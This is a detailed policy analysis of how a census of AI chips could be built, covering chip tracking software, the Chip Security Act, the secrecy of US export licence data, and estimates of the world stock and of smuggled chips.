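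Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes Fleet Intelligence as a free service with open-source code that also monitors chip health. Customers therefore have a reason to install it besides compliance. A US server seller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin he would gladly promise to use it if that helped his customers get approval to buy chips.

The software covers more than 100,000 data center chips. Even if all were B200s, 100,000 chips would be only about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the world's stock. The new requirement will increase coverage, but it doesn't apply to US neoclouds or to the large US cloud companies, which have far more chips.

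### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of verification. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. As of early December, congressional leaders planned to attach it to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on December 3. Leaders expected to release the final text within days, and neither chamber had voted on it.

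The same package includes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this mechanism could be a timed signal or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. An earlier draft published by the House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted certifications from US-headquartered companies that all their chips were accounted for.

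The choice of mechanism matters a great deal for a census. Timed signals linked to a registry could produce a new result for every working chip each day, while a company's certificate might contain no serial numbers. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. Commerce could fix this by requiring inspections at short notice.

Even a strict version of the requirement would leave out most chips because it would apply only to chips sent to foreign countries or changing hands there. If the United States continues to receive 72 percent of new computing power, about the same share of new chips would need no mechanism. A chip already in Malaysia would need one only if its owner sold or moved it after the requirement took effect.

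BIS has considered a form of this idea before. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an operator seeking national validated status had to be able to show that its chips had not left the country. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS named timed signals as one possible way to do this.

### Objections and replies

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account. Fleet Intelligence has since weakened the claim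 of infeasibility, but it hasn't shown that tracking would work against owners who try to defeat it.

A better objection is that the tracking software could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that flaws in the software could spread to the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, replies that the text rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. This addresses the fear that Washington could use the Act to switch off customers' chips, but not the concern about ordinary software flaws. The best remedies for those flaws are probably keeping the program very small and having outsiders test it.

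In July, Beijing called all three measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese officials have also worried about what American chips might contain, and in 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Publishing the software's code would help, but Chinese engineers would still have to trust the parts built into the chip. If both countries agreed to a halt, their governments could examine the software together and each run some of the landmarks. A third party certified only by BIS would not be neutral enough for China.

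Companies may also object that location data reveal details of their business. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that could measure its own location and report only that it was in an allowed area. This would protect privacy well and might be enough for export enforcement. It would be much less useful for a census, because inspectors can't find a chip if they know only that it is somewhere in Malaysia.

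Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. A registry therefore needs the operator's name as well as the site, but the location is still worth knowing when the user is unknown.

### Which chips could join late

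A registry for a halt would also have to cover chips that already have owners. Nearly any of them could join late if registration meant only entering a serial number, provided the owner cooperated. Fewer could join a system of remote checks:

| Chips | Remote checks after sale |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes, with software from Nvidia |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | Probably, but with weaker protection |
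| Nvidia A100 and older | Not with the attestation that Nvidia introduced for the H100 |
| Google, Amazon and Huawei chips | Only if their designers provide a suitable system |
| Any chip in storage | Not until someone connects it |
| Smuggled or deliberately hidden chips | Only if their owners cooperate |

Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the timing check on the H100. The chip also seems to have protection against "rollback", in which an owner reinstalls old software to remove a new security feature. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that this protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips might be necessary.

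Measuring the chips themselves might avoid the need for a stored key. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip behave slightly differently, and this behavior can serve as a fingerprint. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. It is still unknown whether the method could tell millions of chips apart. An inspector would also need to record each chip's fingerprint before relying on it, so registering chips late would require one trustworthy measurement of every chip.

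Little of the current stock is too old to be covered. Companies bought only about 3 percent of today's computing power before 2024, and much of that was already H100s. If Nvidia's share of the stock is about two-thirds, as it was of shipments in late 2025, a system limited to Nvidia's newer chips could in principle cover about 35 million H100-equivalents.

Owners who refuse to register their chips are a harder problem. Nvidia can make installing its software a condition of future sales or support, but an owner who needs neither can keep running old software. Owners of the Nvidia chips already in China are the clearest example, and registering those chips remotely would require Beijing's help.

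Production lists from chip designers would make it easier to notice when owners refuse to register their chips. If Nvidia gave a registry the serial number and first buyer of every board it had made, anyone could remove from the list the boards that owners had registered or scrapped. The remaining entries would be the missing boards, each listed with its first buyer.

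## Who may see US export license data

If BIS kept a registry of AI chips, the entry for a missing board would name its first buyer. That name would be confidential under US law, as license files are. BIS could use the entry to look for the board, but a Chinese official checking on a halt could not see the entry unless the US government released it.

### The secrecy clause for license files

The main rule is section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which appears in the U.S. Code as subsection (h) of *§ 4820. Enforcement*. It protects information that BIS receives through license applications, reporting and record-keeping requirements, investigations and similar work. BIS's licensing decisions are also confidential. The rule would also cover the inventory reports planned for validated data centers and suppliers' monthly sales reports, because both are reporting requirements.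 The Secretary of Commerce can release protected information after determining that doing so is in the national interest.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold records that another law keeps secret. BIS can therefore refuse to give a researcher the license file for the 10,000 H200s in the earlier example, even if nothing in the file is sensitive.

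However, BIS can't withhold everything. The law firm Husch Blackwell requested the documents behind BIS's decision to blacklist the Chinese memory maker YMTC. BIS found 553 pages and at first released none. In October 2025, a federal judge ruled that BIS had taken "too expansive a view" of the secrecy clause, according to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025). He did not order BIS to release the documents. The ruling may help people who want BIS's internal memos, but it probably won't help people who want chip counts, since most counts come from applications and required reports.

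Country totals may be easier to get than license details. The D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), a case under an earlier export law, describes Commerce's response to a 1990s request from the Wisconsin Project, a group that works against nuclear proliferation. Commerce provided aggregate figures for the countries in the request but withheld the applicants, buyers and values.

### The separate rule for customs filings

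A separate provision of the U.S. Code exempts export filings from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that the exemption is contrary to the national interest. Under eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, federal agencies can use the filings for official purposes such as statistics and export enforcement. If the Secretary releases any filings, the release can limit who else may see them.

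Exporters can get copies only of their own filings, and may not give the official filings to a foreign government for any purpose. The ban applies to the filings, so an exporter could presumably still show a foreign inspector its own invoice for the same servers.

### Access today

| Who | License files | Customs export filings |
|---|---|---|
| US export enforcement agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Other US agencies | Case by case | With Commerce's authorization |
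| Congressional committees | On request from the chair or the senior minority member | No specific right in the customs rule |
| Allied governments | No specific right | Only if the Secretary releases them |
| Courts | As evidence, or to decide whether BIS may withhold them | As evidence in enforcement cases |
| Researchers | Totals, and whatever Congress or the courts make public | Published trade statistics |

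A US agency running a census could therefore get license files fairly easily. It is less clear whether allied governments could. Section 1761(h) restricts "public disclosure", and giving a file to Japanese officials in confidence is arguably not public. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) interpreted an earlier version of the law this way, but it covered only sharing with other US agencies. A separate criminal law bars federal employees from revealing trade secrets without legal authority.

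A December 2025 law on US investment abroad explicitly allows officials to share protected information with allies when national security requires it. A similar clause for export licenses would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clearer legal authority to share license data with allies. BIS says that recent trade agreements require partner countries to coordinate with the United States on export enforcement, so it has reason to want such a clause.

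### Congressional requests in 2025 and 2026

The senior minority member of a committee that oversees export controls can demand license files without the majority's support. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks used this power on December 22, 2025, to request by January 12 records on H200 sales to China, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025). They received information about the first approved license nearly two months late, according to *Warren, Meeks Statement on Trump Administration’s Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales* (Senate Banking Committee). They could not publish the details because a committee may release confidential information only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

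Warren made two more requests in July 2026. In the first, she demanded records on the foundry rule by August 7 (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). In the second, also published by the committee, she asked for BIS's 2024 annual report and the number of license applications BIS had received but not processed. BIS does not appear to have answered either request publicly.

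The largest release came on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of license applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000 of these were for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 were for Alibaba. Tencent's total exceeds the limit of 100,000 chips per company reported in August.

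The approvals date from December 2025 through May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The first H200s reached China in August, so buyers have since used some of these licenses. But Nvidia's reported sales to China were only about 70,000 to 96,000 chips, so the approvals covered at least nine times that number. Outsiders could not measure this gap until November.

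It is unclear how the release met the requirement that the full committee decide. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) cites the chairman's authority under the Export Control Reform Act but does not mention a vote.

Democrats sent several more requests that month. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they asked three parts of the administration to preserve records on Nvidia exports to China. In another, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they alleged that some approved Chinese buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses. If so, those buyers' license files would not help locate the chips. EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) reports a third request, for records about the Singapore cloud company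 Megaspeed, with answers due on December 1. Preservation requests give Congress no new information, but they could keep files available for a later census.

### The 2025 reporting law

Since August 2025, BIS has also had to send two congressional committees a yearly report without waiting for a request. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the report to list each license application's item, end user, location, estimated value and outcome. The report must also give the date, place and result of related end-use checks.

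The reports will be of limited use for counting chips. They don't have to include quantities, and they cover only buyers that are both in a D:5 country and on BIS's Entity List or military end-user list. Tencent and Alibaba are on a separate Defense Department list, which isn't enough for the reports to cover them. A buyer in Malaysia would not be covered either. BIS says it granted only 16 new licenses to Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, across all products.

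Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that Congress could already have requested everything in the annual reports that Commerce must now send it. The first report was due in August 2026, and it is unclear whether BIS delivered it. BIS can publish the aggregate statistics, but the individual entries are secret.

### The case for secrecy

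Secrecy can make companies' reports more complete. A seller has to name the buyer to get a license, whether or not the file will become public, but it has more choice about what else to tell BIS. If it suspects that a customer is reselling servers, it is more likely to say so when the customer can't read the application. An operator that has lost track of 40 servers may also be more willing to admit it to BIS than to investors.

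Warren herself made a similar argument in February 2025, when she feared that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency would gain access to Commerce's files. Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Seeks to Block DOGE Access to Commerce Trade Secrets Export Licenses* (2025) reports that she warned companies might stop submitting data. She also worried that China could hack a copy of the files stored in an unsecured database.

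Commerce has also promised applicants confidentiality. In a 1987 case published by Justia, it said it had given such assurances when it obtained license holders' identities, and that their names could help competitors. Exporters worry about leaks from Congress for a similar reason. In Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025), one lawyer said a company might be able to sue after a leak, but its reputation would already have suffered.

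Publication could also help smugglers, who could learn from a list of end-use checks which addresses BIS had visited and which buyers it suspected. The 2025 reporting law therefore excludes information that might jeopardize an ongoing investigation, even from reports to Congress.

These are good reasons not to publish files that name individual buyers, especially while BIS depends on sellers to report suspicious orders. They are much weaker reasons not to publish totals for countries with many buyers. Nobody seems to have measured how much more companies tell BIS because the files are secret. BIS could use Mast's release as a rough test by checking whether applications filed after November 19 contain less optional detail than earlier ones.

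### Legal steps for sharing data during a halt

If the United States agreed to a halt, it might have to give chip data to an international inspection body or directly to China. The legal steps would depend on the records:

- **License files:** The Secretary of Commerce would have to determine that releasing them was in the national interest. The 1981 Justice Department opinion concluded that such a decision could cover a whole class of information and that the president could direct it. The current law has similar wording, so one decision could probably cover every foreign site's address and chip count.
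- **Customs filings:** The Secretary would need to make a separate decision under the customs law.
- **Survey answers under the Defense Production Act:** The president would have to determine that withholding them was contrary to the national defense.
- **Chips inside the United States:** The government would first have to collect the data, preferably under a new law.

A new law covering all four would also be more durable than a Secretary's decision to share the data, which a later Secretary could reverse. Congress could model it on the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its *Confidentiality of information* section in the U.S. Code exempts companies' declarations from FOIA but allows their disclosure to the treaty's inspection body. It also allows other releases in the national interest, with notice to the companies affected.

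China would want its own declarations kept confidential. Section 1761(h) already protects information that BIS obtains under an international agreement, so an American competitor could not use FOIA to get Huawei's chip counts.

US companies' main objection would be the loss of trade secrets. When Congress debated the earlier law in 1979, members worried that foreign competitors could learn American exporters' customers and prices without having to reveal their own. A halt in which both countries declared their chips would reduce that imbalance. The government could also leave out prices, which a census doesn't need. Customer names are harder to leave out, because inspectors need to know who operates the chips.

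Sharing the list carries a greater security risk than keeping a domestic register, because the list would go to the country most able to use it for spying or sabotage. Small, little-known sites would again be the most exposed. The United States has more than ten times as many chips as China is roughly estimated to have, so it would probably reveal more sites. If the halt collapsed, the United States could not take the list back. It would be safer to share the addresses of large sites first, and those of small sites only when inspectors were ready to visit. License and data center applications also contain security plans and network descriptions, most of which inspectors wouldn't need.

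### Totals, ranges and inspectors

Country totals reveal the least about individual companies. US law already makes this kind of disclosure the default for weapons. According to eCFR's *Disclosure of information*, the Arms Export Control Act treats the countries, types and quantities of licensed weapons separately from the rest of the license file, which is secret. BIS could publish similar totals for AI chips, combining countries that have only one or two buyers.

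An outsider could compare the declared totals with production estimates, but this would catch only very large errors. If the United States declared 40 million H100-equivalents and outside estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, any total from about 27 million to 60 million would be plausible. A discrepancy of 13,000 H100s, the number needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations, would go unnoticed.

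Declaring a range of chip counts for each site would allow a closer check. Outsiders could compare a declaration of "300,000 to 500,000 chips" at Abilene with the site's power use and cooling equipment, and the company would reveal little that satellite images don't already show. But a company could add 9,000 chips to a site declared at 10,000 to 20,000 without leaving the range, and with two such sites it could hide enough chips for the 90-day run.

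Giving the full list only to inspectors would allow much stronger checks. They could visit randomly chosen sites, compare serial numbers and report only whether the declarations matched. China would not need to see the list, but it would have to trust the inspectors or have its own nationals among them. Washington would worry about what Chinese inspectors told Beijing. Inspectors would also need other evidence to find sites missing from the list.

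### Sealed figures that owners can reveal later

A cryptographic commitment lets an owner fix a figure now without revealing it. It works like a sealed envelope:

1. The owner writes a record, such as "10,000 H200s at this address on January 1", and adds a long random number.
2. A computer runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The owner publishes the code.
3. If inspectors later ask, the owner reveals the record and the random number. The inspectors repeat the calculation and check that they get the same code.

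With a sound hash function, it is impractical to work out the record from the code or to find a different record that produces the same code. Without the random number, someone who knew the address, date and chip model could find the chip count by trying every value up to a million until one produced the code.

A country with 1,024 sites could publish one code for all of them by combining the sites' codes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until only one remained. It could then reveal one site to inspectors by giving them that site's record, its random number and ten other codes, without revealing the other 1,023 records.

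Another kind of commitment lets outsiders check a total without seeing the figures for each site. For a site with *a* chips and a secret random number *r*, the commitment is g^a × h^r, where *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical system. Multiplying the commitments for two sites gives:

(g^a × h^r) × (g^b × h^s) = g^(a+b) × h^(r+s)

The country reveals only *a* + *b* and *r* + *s*, which lets anyone check that the total matches the sealed figures. It must also prove that no sealed figure is negative, because otherwise an entry of −3,000 chips could cancel out 3,000 real ones.

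Commitments prevent an owner from later changing what it declared. If the Johor operator sealed a record of 10,000 chips and moved 4,000 of them before an inspection, it could not claim to have had only 6,000 all along. If inspectors found a site with no sealed record, its owner could not claim to have declared it. But commitments do not show that a figure was true when the owner sealed it. An owner with 10,000 chips could seal a record of 6,000, and only a visit or other outside evidence would reveal the lie.

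The approach could also help with small American sites, whose addresses are risky to collect before a halt but easy to falsify afterward. Their owners could send the government a new code every quarter and keep the records themselves, so there would be no central list of addresses to steal. If a halt began, the government would ask for the records and random numbers. If an owner claimed to have lost them, the government would have good reason to inspect that site early.

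## Adding up the records and measuring the gap

The count below starts from the estimated world stock of AI chips on December 31, 2026, sorts the chips by the kind of record each should have, and shows how many have none. It starts from an estimate because outsiders can't add up BIS's files, most of which the law keeps secret. Some of the figures are guesses that BIS could replace with actual numbers.

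### Rules for adding

Each chip goes in one row. A chip in the United States goes in the US row, whoever owns it. A chip abroad goes in the row for its most recent lawful sale, or in the diverted row if someone diverted it.

The rule matters most for smuggled chips, because investigators can see the same chip twice. Epoch AI thinks some of the $1 billion of chips the Financial Times found on the Chinese black market in 2025 may have come from the servers in the Super Micro case. It therefore blends its two smuggling estimates, one based on diversions and one on black-market sales, rather than adding them, which would nearly double the total.

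A chip counts from the day its owner installs it. Nvidia's H200 sales to China show how much the choice of date matters:

| Measure | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested in license applications, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3,444,160 |
| Approved by BIS in that period | 879,868 |
| Stored in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Sold in one quarter, judging by revenue | 70,000 to 96,000 |
| Installed | Unknown, perhaps tens of thousands |

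The first two figures, which include some AMD chips, come from a BIS summary dated May 11, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). One application alone was to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" chips had shipped.

The figure of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong comes from two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $25,000 to $35,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion to $21 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion of chips Nvidia sold in China that quarter. So most of them probably still belong to Nvidia, or to server makers that Nvidia billed outside China. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips.

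A halt census would still need to include the Hong Kong chips, since someone could install them within weeks. They belong on a separate list of stored chips, with their own address.

Sales figures need a similar correction for timing. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so Epoch AI spreads Nvidia's sales across calendar quarters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also accounts for the delay between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips.

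A resale moves a chip to a new owner, and sometimes to a new row, but adds nothing to the total. Failed and retired chips come off it. On the earlier estimates, that gives:

55 million delivered − 4 million not yet installed − 1 million failed = 50 million installed

The same calculation gives 41 million for the low estimate of deliveries (45 million) and 59 million for the high estimate (66 million). If installation took three months instead of five weeks, the main figure would fall to 43 million.

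### The count

All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents. An asterisk marks rows where only BIS could supply the true figure, using its own files and the customs filings it can see. Letters refer to the assumptions listed below the table.

| Row | Estimate | Range | Strongest evidence in US files | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 36.0 | 30–42 | Shipment record, often without the type of chip | A, B |
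| Licensed exports* | 1.0 | 0.5–1.9 | Shipment record, plus a physical check for an unknown share | C |
| Exports reported but unlicensed* | 0.9 | 0.5–1.8 | Shipment record | C |
| Exports with neither | 7.8 | 4.6–10.5 | None | B, C, D |
| Diverted chips | 0.7 | 0.3–1.6 | At best, a shipment record for the wrong place | E |
| Never subject to US records | 1.6 | 1.0–2.5 | None | D, F |
| Not placed | 2.0 | 0–3 | None | G |
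| **World** | **50** | **41–59** | | A |

- **A.** Companies will have taken delivery of 55 million by the end of 2026, with the delays and failures above.
- **B.** Epoch's shares for deliveries since 2022 still hold, with 72 percent in the United States and 18 percent outside both the United States and China.
- **C.** BIS licensed 10 percent of the chips in those other countries. Another 10 percent left the United States with a customs filing, or appear in a supplier's report, but had no license. Both shares could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent.
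- **D.** China made about 0.5 million of the 1.1 million that it made or legally bought through 2025, and Nvidia sold it the other 0.6 million without licenses.
- **E.** Epoch's smuggling estimate is right, all the smuggled chips are in China, and nobody smuggled any in 2026.
- **F.** Huawei makes 0.88 million in 2026, and Cambricon meets its target.
- **G.** China has 10 percent of the world's stock, or 5 million, of which the other rows explain only 3 million.

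Assumption C is the weakest. No public source gives either share, so the 10 percent figures are placeholders until BIS looks up the actual ones. If both shares were 20 percent, 1.8 million H100-equivalents would move out of the row for exports with neither record. That change would be large for BIS but small compared with the world total.

Assumption D has slightly better support. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, equivalent in computing power to about 220,000 H100s. Nvidia's share of the 1.1 million must be at least about 220,000. Those H20s would be about 1.5 million physical chips.

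Assumption E is wrong in one respect, because smuggling did not stop on January 1. The 2 million in the "not placed" row could include chips smuggled in 2026, though a fall in China's share is a more likely explanation. Outside evidence on Chinese sites is too limited to settle this. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Epoch AI estimates that one large site using Huawei's chips, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

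### How much of the stock the records locate

The next table puts each chip under the strongest evidence for it, as a share of the 50 million.

| Strongest evidence | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Physical check | 0% | 2% |
| Installed-chip report | 0% | 0.5% |
| Export record that names a foreign recipient | 2% | 5.5% |
| US import entry | 72% | 72% |
| No US record, or one for the wrong place | 26% | 20% |

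The low case uses the bottom of the range for both kinds of recorded export and assumes that BIS has no check recent enough to trust. The high case uses the top of both ranges. It also assumes that BIS has visited half the licensed chips, and that Nvidia hands over its data on the roughly 100,000 chips that run its Fleet Intelligence software, all of them B200s.

The 72 percent depends on import entries that rarely identify the chips or the data center. Without those entries, US files link only 2 to 8 percent of the world's computing power to a named recipient, and the address given may be an office rather than the data center.

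Evidence from outside the government covers far more. Epoch's satellite survey includes sites with an estimated 46 percent of the world's working AI computing power. Inspectors could visit those sites, but they would have only an estimate of the chips inside and no inventory to check. Sellers sometimes have better figures. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's data centers covered 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the world's stock, depending on the chip models. That may be more than BIS has ever checked in person.

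### What the residual can show

The residual is what remains after subtracting the recorded chips from the estimated total:

residual = estimated stock − recorded chips

Counting only export records that name a recipient leaves a residual of about 48 million, or 96 percent of the stock. Nearly all of it is lawful chips that nobody had to report, so at this stage the residual measures gaps in the rules and provides almost no information about hiding.

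It becomes more useful once owners have to declare their chips. Suppose a halt begins and the declarations add up to 47 million. The residual is 3 million, but the true stock could be anywhere from 41 to 59 million, so the true number of undeclared chips could be zero or 12 million. (At the low end the subtraction gives minus 6 million, which would mean that some owners had declared the same chips twice.)

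Even a much better estimate of the total would leave room for a great deal. An error of 10 percent is 5 million H100-equivalents, which is:

- 385 clusters of 13,000 H100s, each able to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days;
- about 30 clusters of 169,000, the size needed for the guessed-at largest runs of 2026;
- five data centers the size of Abilene;
- more than seven times Epoch's estimate of all the chips smuggled to China through 2025.

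A 10 percent error in the worldwide stock would be smaller than a single 13,000-chip cluster only if the stock were under 130,000 chips. A worldwide residual near zero therefore can't rule out a hidden cluster.

A large residual is more informative. If owners declared only 30 million, 11 million would be missing even on the lowest estimate of the stock. Inspectors could then repeat the subtraction for each designer, country and owner to see where the shortfall was concentrated.

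The subtraction works best at the scale of a single company, because both numbers can be actual counts. The roughly 50,000 chips unaccounted for at Megaspeed are 37 percent of the company's imports, much too large a share to be a rounding error. Epoch estimates that they equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which would be 0.2 percent of the world total and too small to detect in a worldwide comparison.

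Some designers' chips are harder to check this way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google's TPUs have the computing capacity of almost 4 million H100s, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range is too wide for a residual of half a million TPUs' worth of computing power to be meaningful unless Google supplies its own figure.

### Checking one trade flow from both ends

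Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on Nvidia's accounts or BIS's files, because the exporting and importing governments record most shipments separately. In the best-studied case, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. Juniewicz analyzes this gap in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

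Some mismatch is normal, partly because China includes freight and insurance in the value of its imports, while Malaysia leaves them out of the value of its exports. Even if those costs were 10 percent of the $0.6 billion Malaysia recorded, they would explain only $60 million of the difference. Shipments that left in one year and arrived in the next would affect only the beginning and end of the two-year period.

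A more serious innocent explanation is that the two countries may record trade differently. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a company assembles a server in Penang and sells it to a dealer in Singapore, who sends it to Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore, even if everyone reports honestly. Comparing Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong with what those two places sent on to China would show how much of the gap arises this way.

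False declarations could explain the rest, and Malaysian officials have caught some. In June they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport declared as "computer components", with Malaysia listed as a transit point, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, falsely labelled as electric components. If those shipments had got through, Malaysia would have recorded them under the wrong code, or perhaps not as exports at all.

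A smuggler has less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because selling restricted US chips isn't illegal in China. That would explain why the Chinese figure is larger. Still, filling the gap would have taken about 260 shipments of $12.2 million each, or five every two weeks for two years. This is possible, but Malaysian customs would have had to miss shipments that often.

Juniewicz says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling, which seems right. Even if the whole trade gap were AI servers, it would account for only about a sixth of the chips in Epoch's estimate of all smuggling. The diverted row already includes those chips, so the gap is evidence for that row, and adding it would count them twice.

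Shipment records for other routes are harder to use. Tom's Hardware reported a 366 percent increase in likely AI chip shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia, but the customs codes also cover ordinary computers. One analyst it quoted thought buyers might be rushing to beat the May 2025 US deadline, or Malaysian companies might just be processing the goods before shipping them elsewhere. Malaysia's import figures would confirm that the goods arrived, but not whether they were AI chips or which explanation is right.

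For the US row, the most useful comparison would be between US imports of servers and the exports to the United States that Taiwan and Mexico record. An analyst would have to leave out Taiwan's exports of circuit boards to Mexico, or the same chips would be counted twice. Singapore's figures are the hardest of the four countries' to interpret because so much of what it exports was made elsewhere. They would help trace a route but are a poor basis for a total.

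### Which data to collect first

A crude way to rank the missing data is to divide the computing power each request would cover by the number of organizations that would have to answer it.

| Order | New data | Who must answer | Millions of H100-equivalents | Per respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips at each site owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 5 companies | 35.5 | 7.1 |
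| 2 | Shipments by model from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | 4 companies | Narrows a range 18 million wide | Up to 4.5 |
| 3 | BIS's own files on AI chip exports | 1 agency | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | Chips at each site of the next 50 owners outside China | 50 companies | 5.8 | 0.12 |

The first row assumes the five companies still own the 71 percent Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. The fourth row assumes the next 50 owners have half of what remains outside China.

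The five inventories rank first by a wide margin. They would replace import entries with reports of installed chips for most of the US row. They would also cover the companies' data centers in Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia, of which BIS has almost no record. The companies must already have these figures in some form to run their data centers. The government's difficulty is legal, because its power to demand the figures may have lapsed or may soon lapse.

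Shipment figures alone would not show where any chips are. But if the designers could report their totals to within 1 percent, the error in the estimate of the world stock would fall from about 9 million to roughly half a million, and the residual would start to be informative. An error of half a million is still enough for 38 of the 90-day clusters. The government should ask for these figures at the same time as the inventories, because each set can be used to check the other.

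BIS could begin with its own files regardless of their place in the table, because it needs nobody's permission to use them. A small team could search for the AI item codes, add up the TPP of what shipped, and attach the result of any physical check. This would replace both guesses in assumption C. It would also show how many AI chips BIS has inspected, which no public account includes.

After the four steps, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents would remain with smaller owners outside China. Reaching those owners would take thousands of forms, so starting with sellers' warranty files and Nvidia's software would probably take less work. Public filings can sometimes help too. Crawford describes Chinese financing records that list up to 764 AI servers and computing modules, many of them in Shanghai. The records don't identify the chips, but an inspector could look for the listed equipment.

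A Chinese declaration doesn't fit the ranking because no US agency can obtain one by sending a form. It would otherwise be near the top, since a single respondent would account for 3 to 5 million H100-equivalents. Physical checks don't fit either, because they add no chips to the count. They are most useful after the inventories arrive, when a few hundred random visits could test declarations covering 35 million H100-equivalents.
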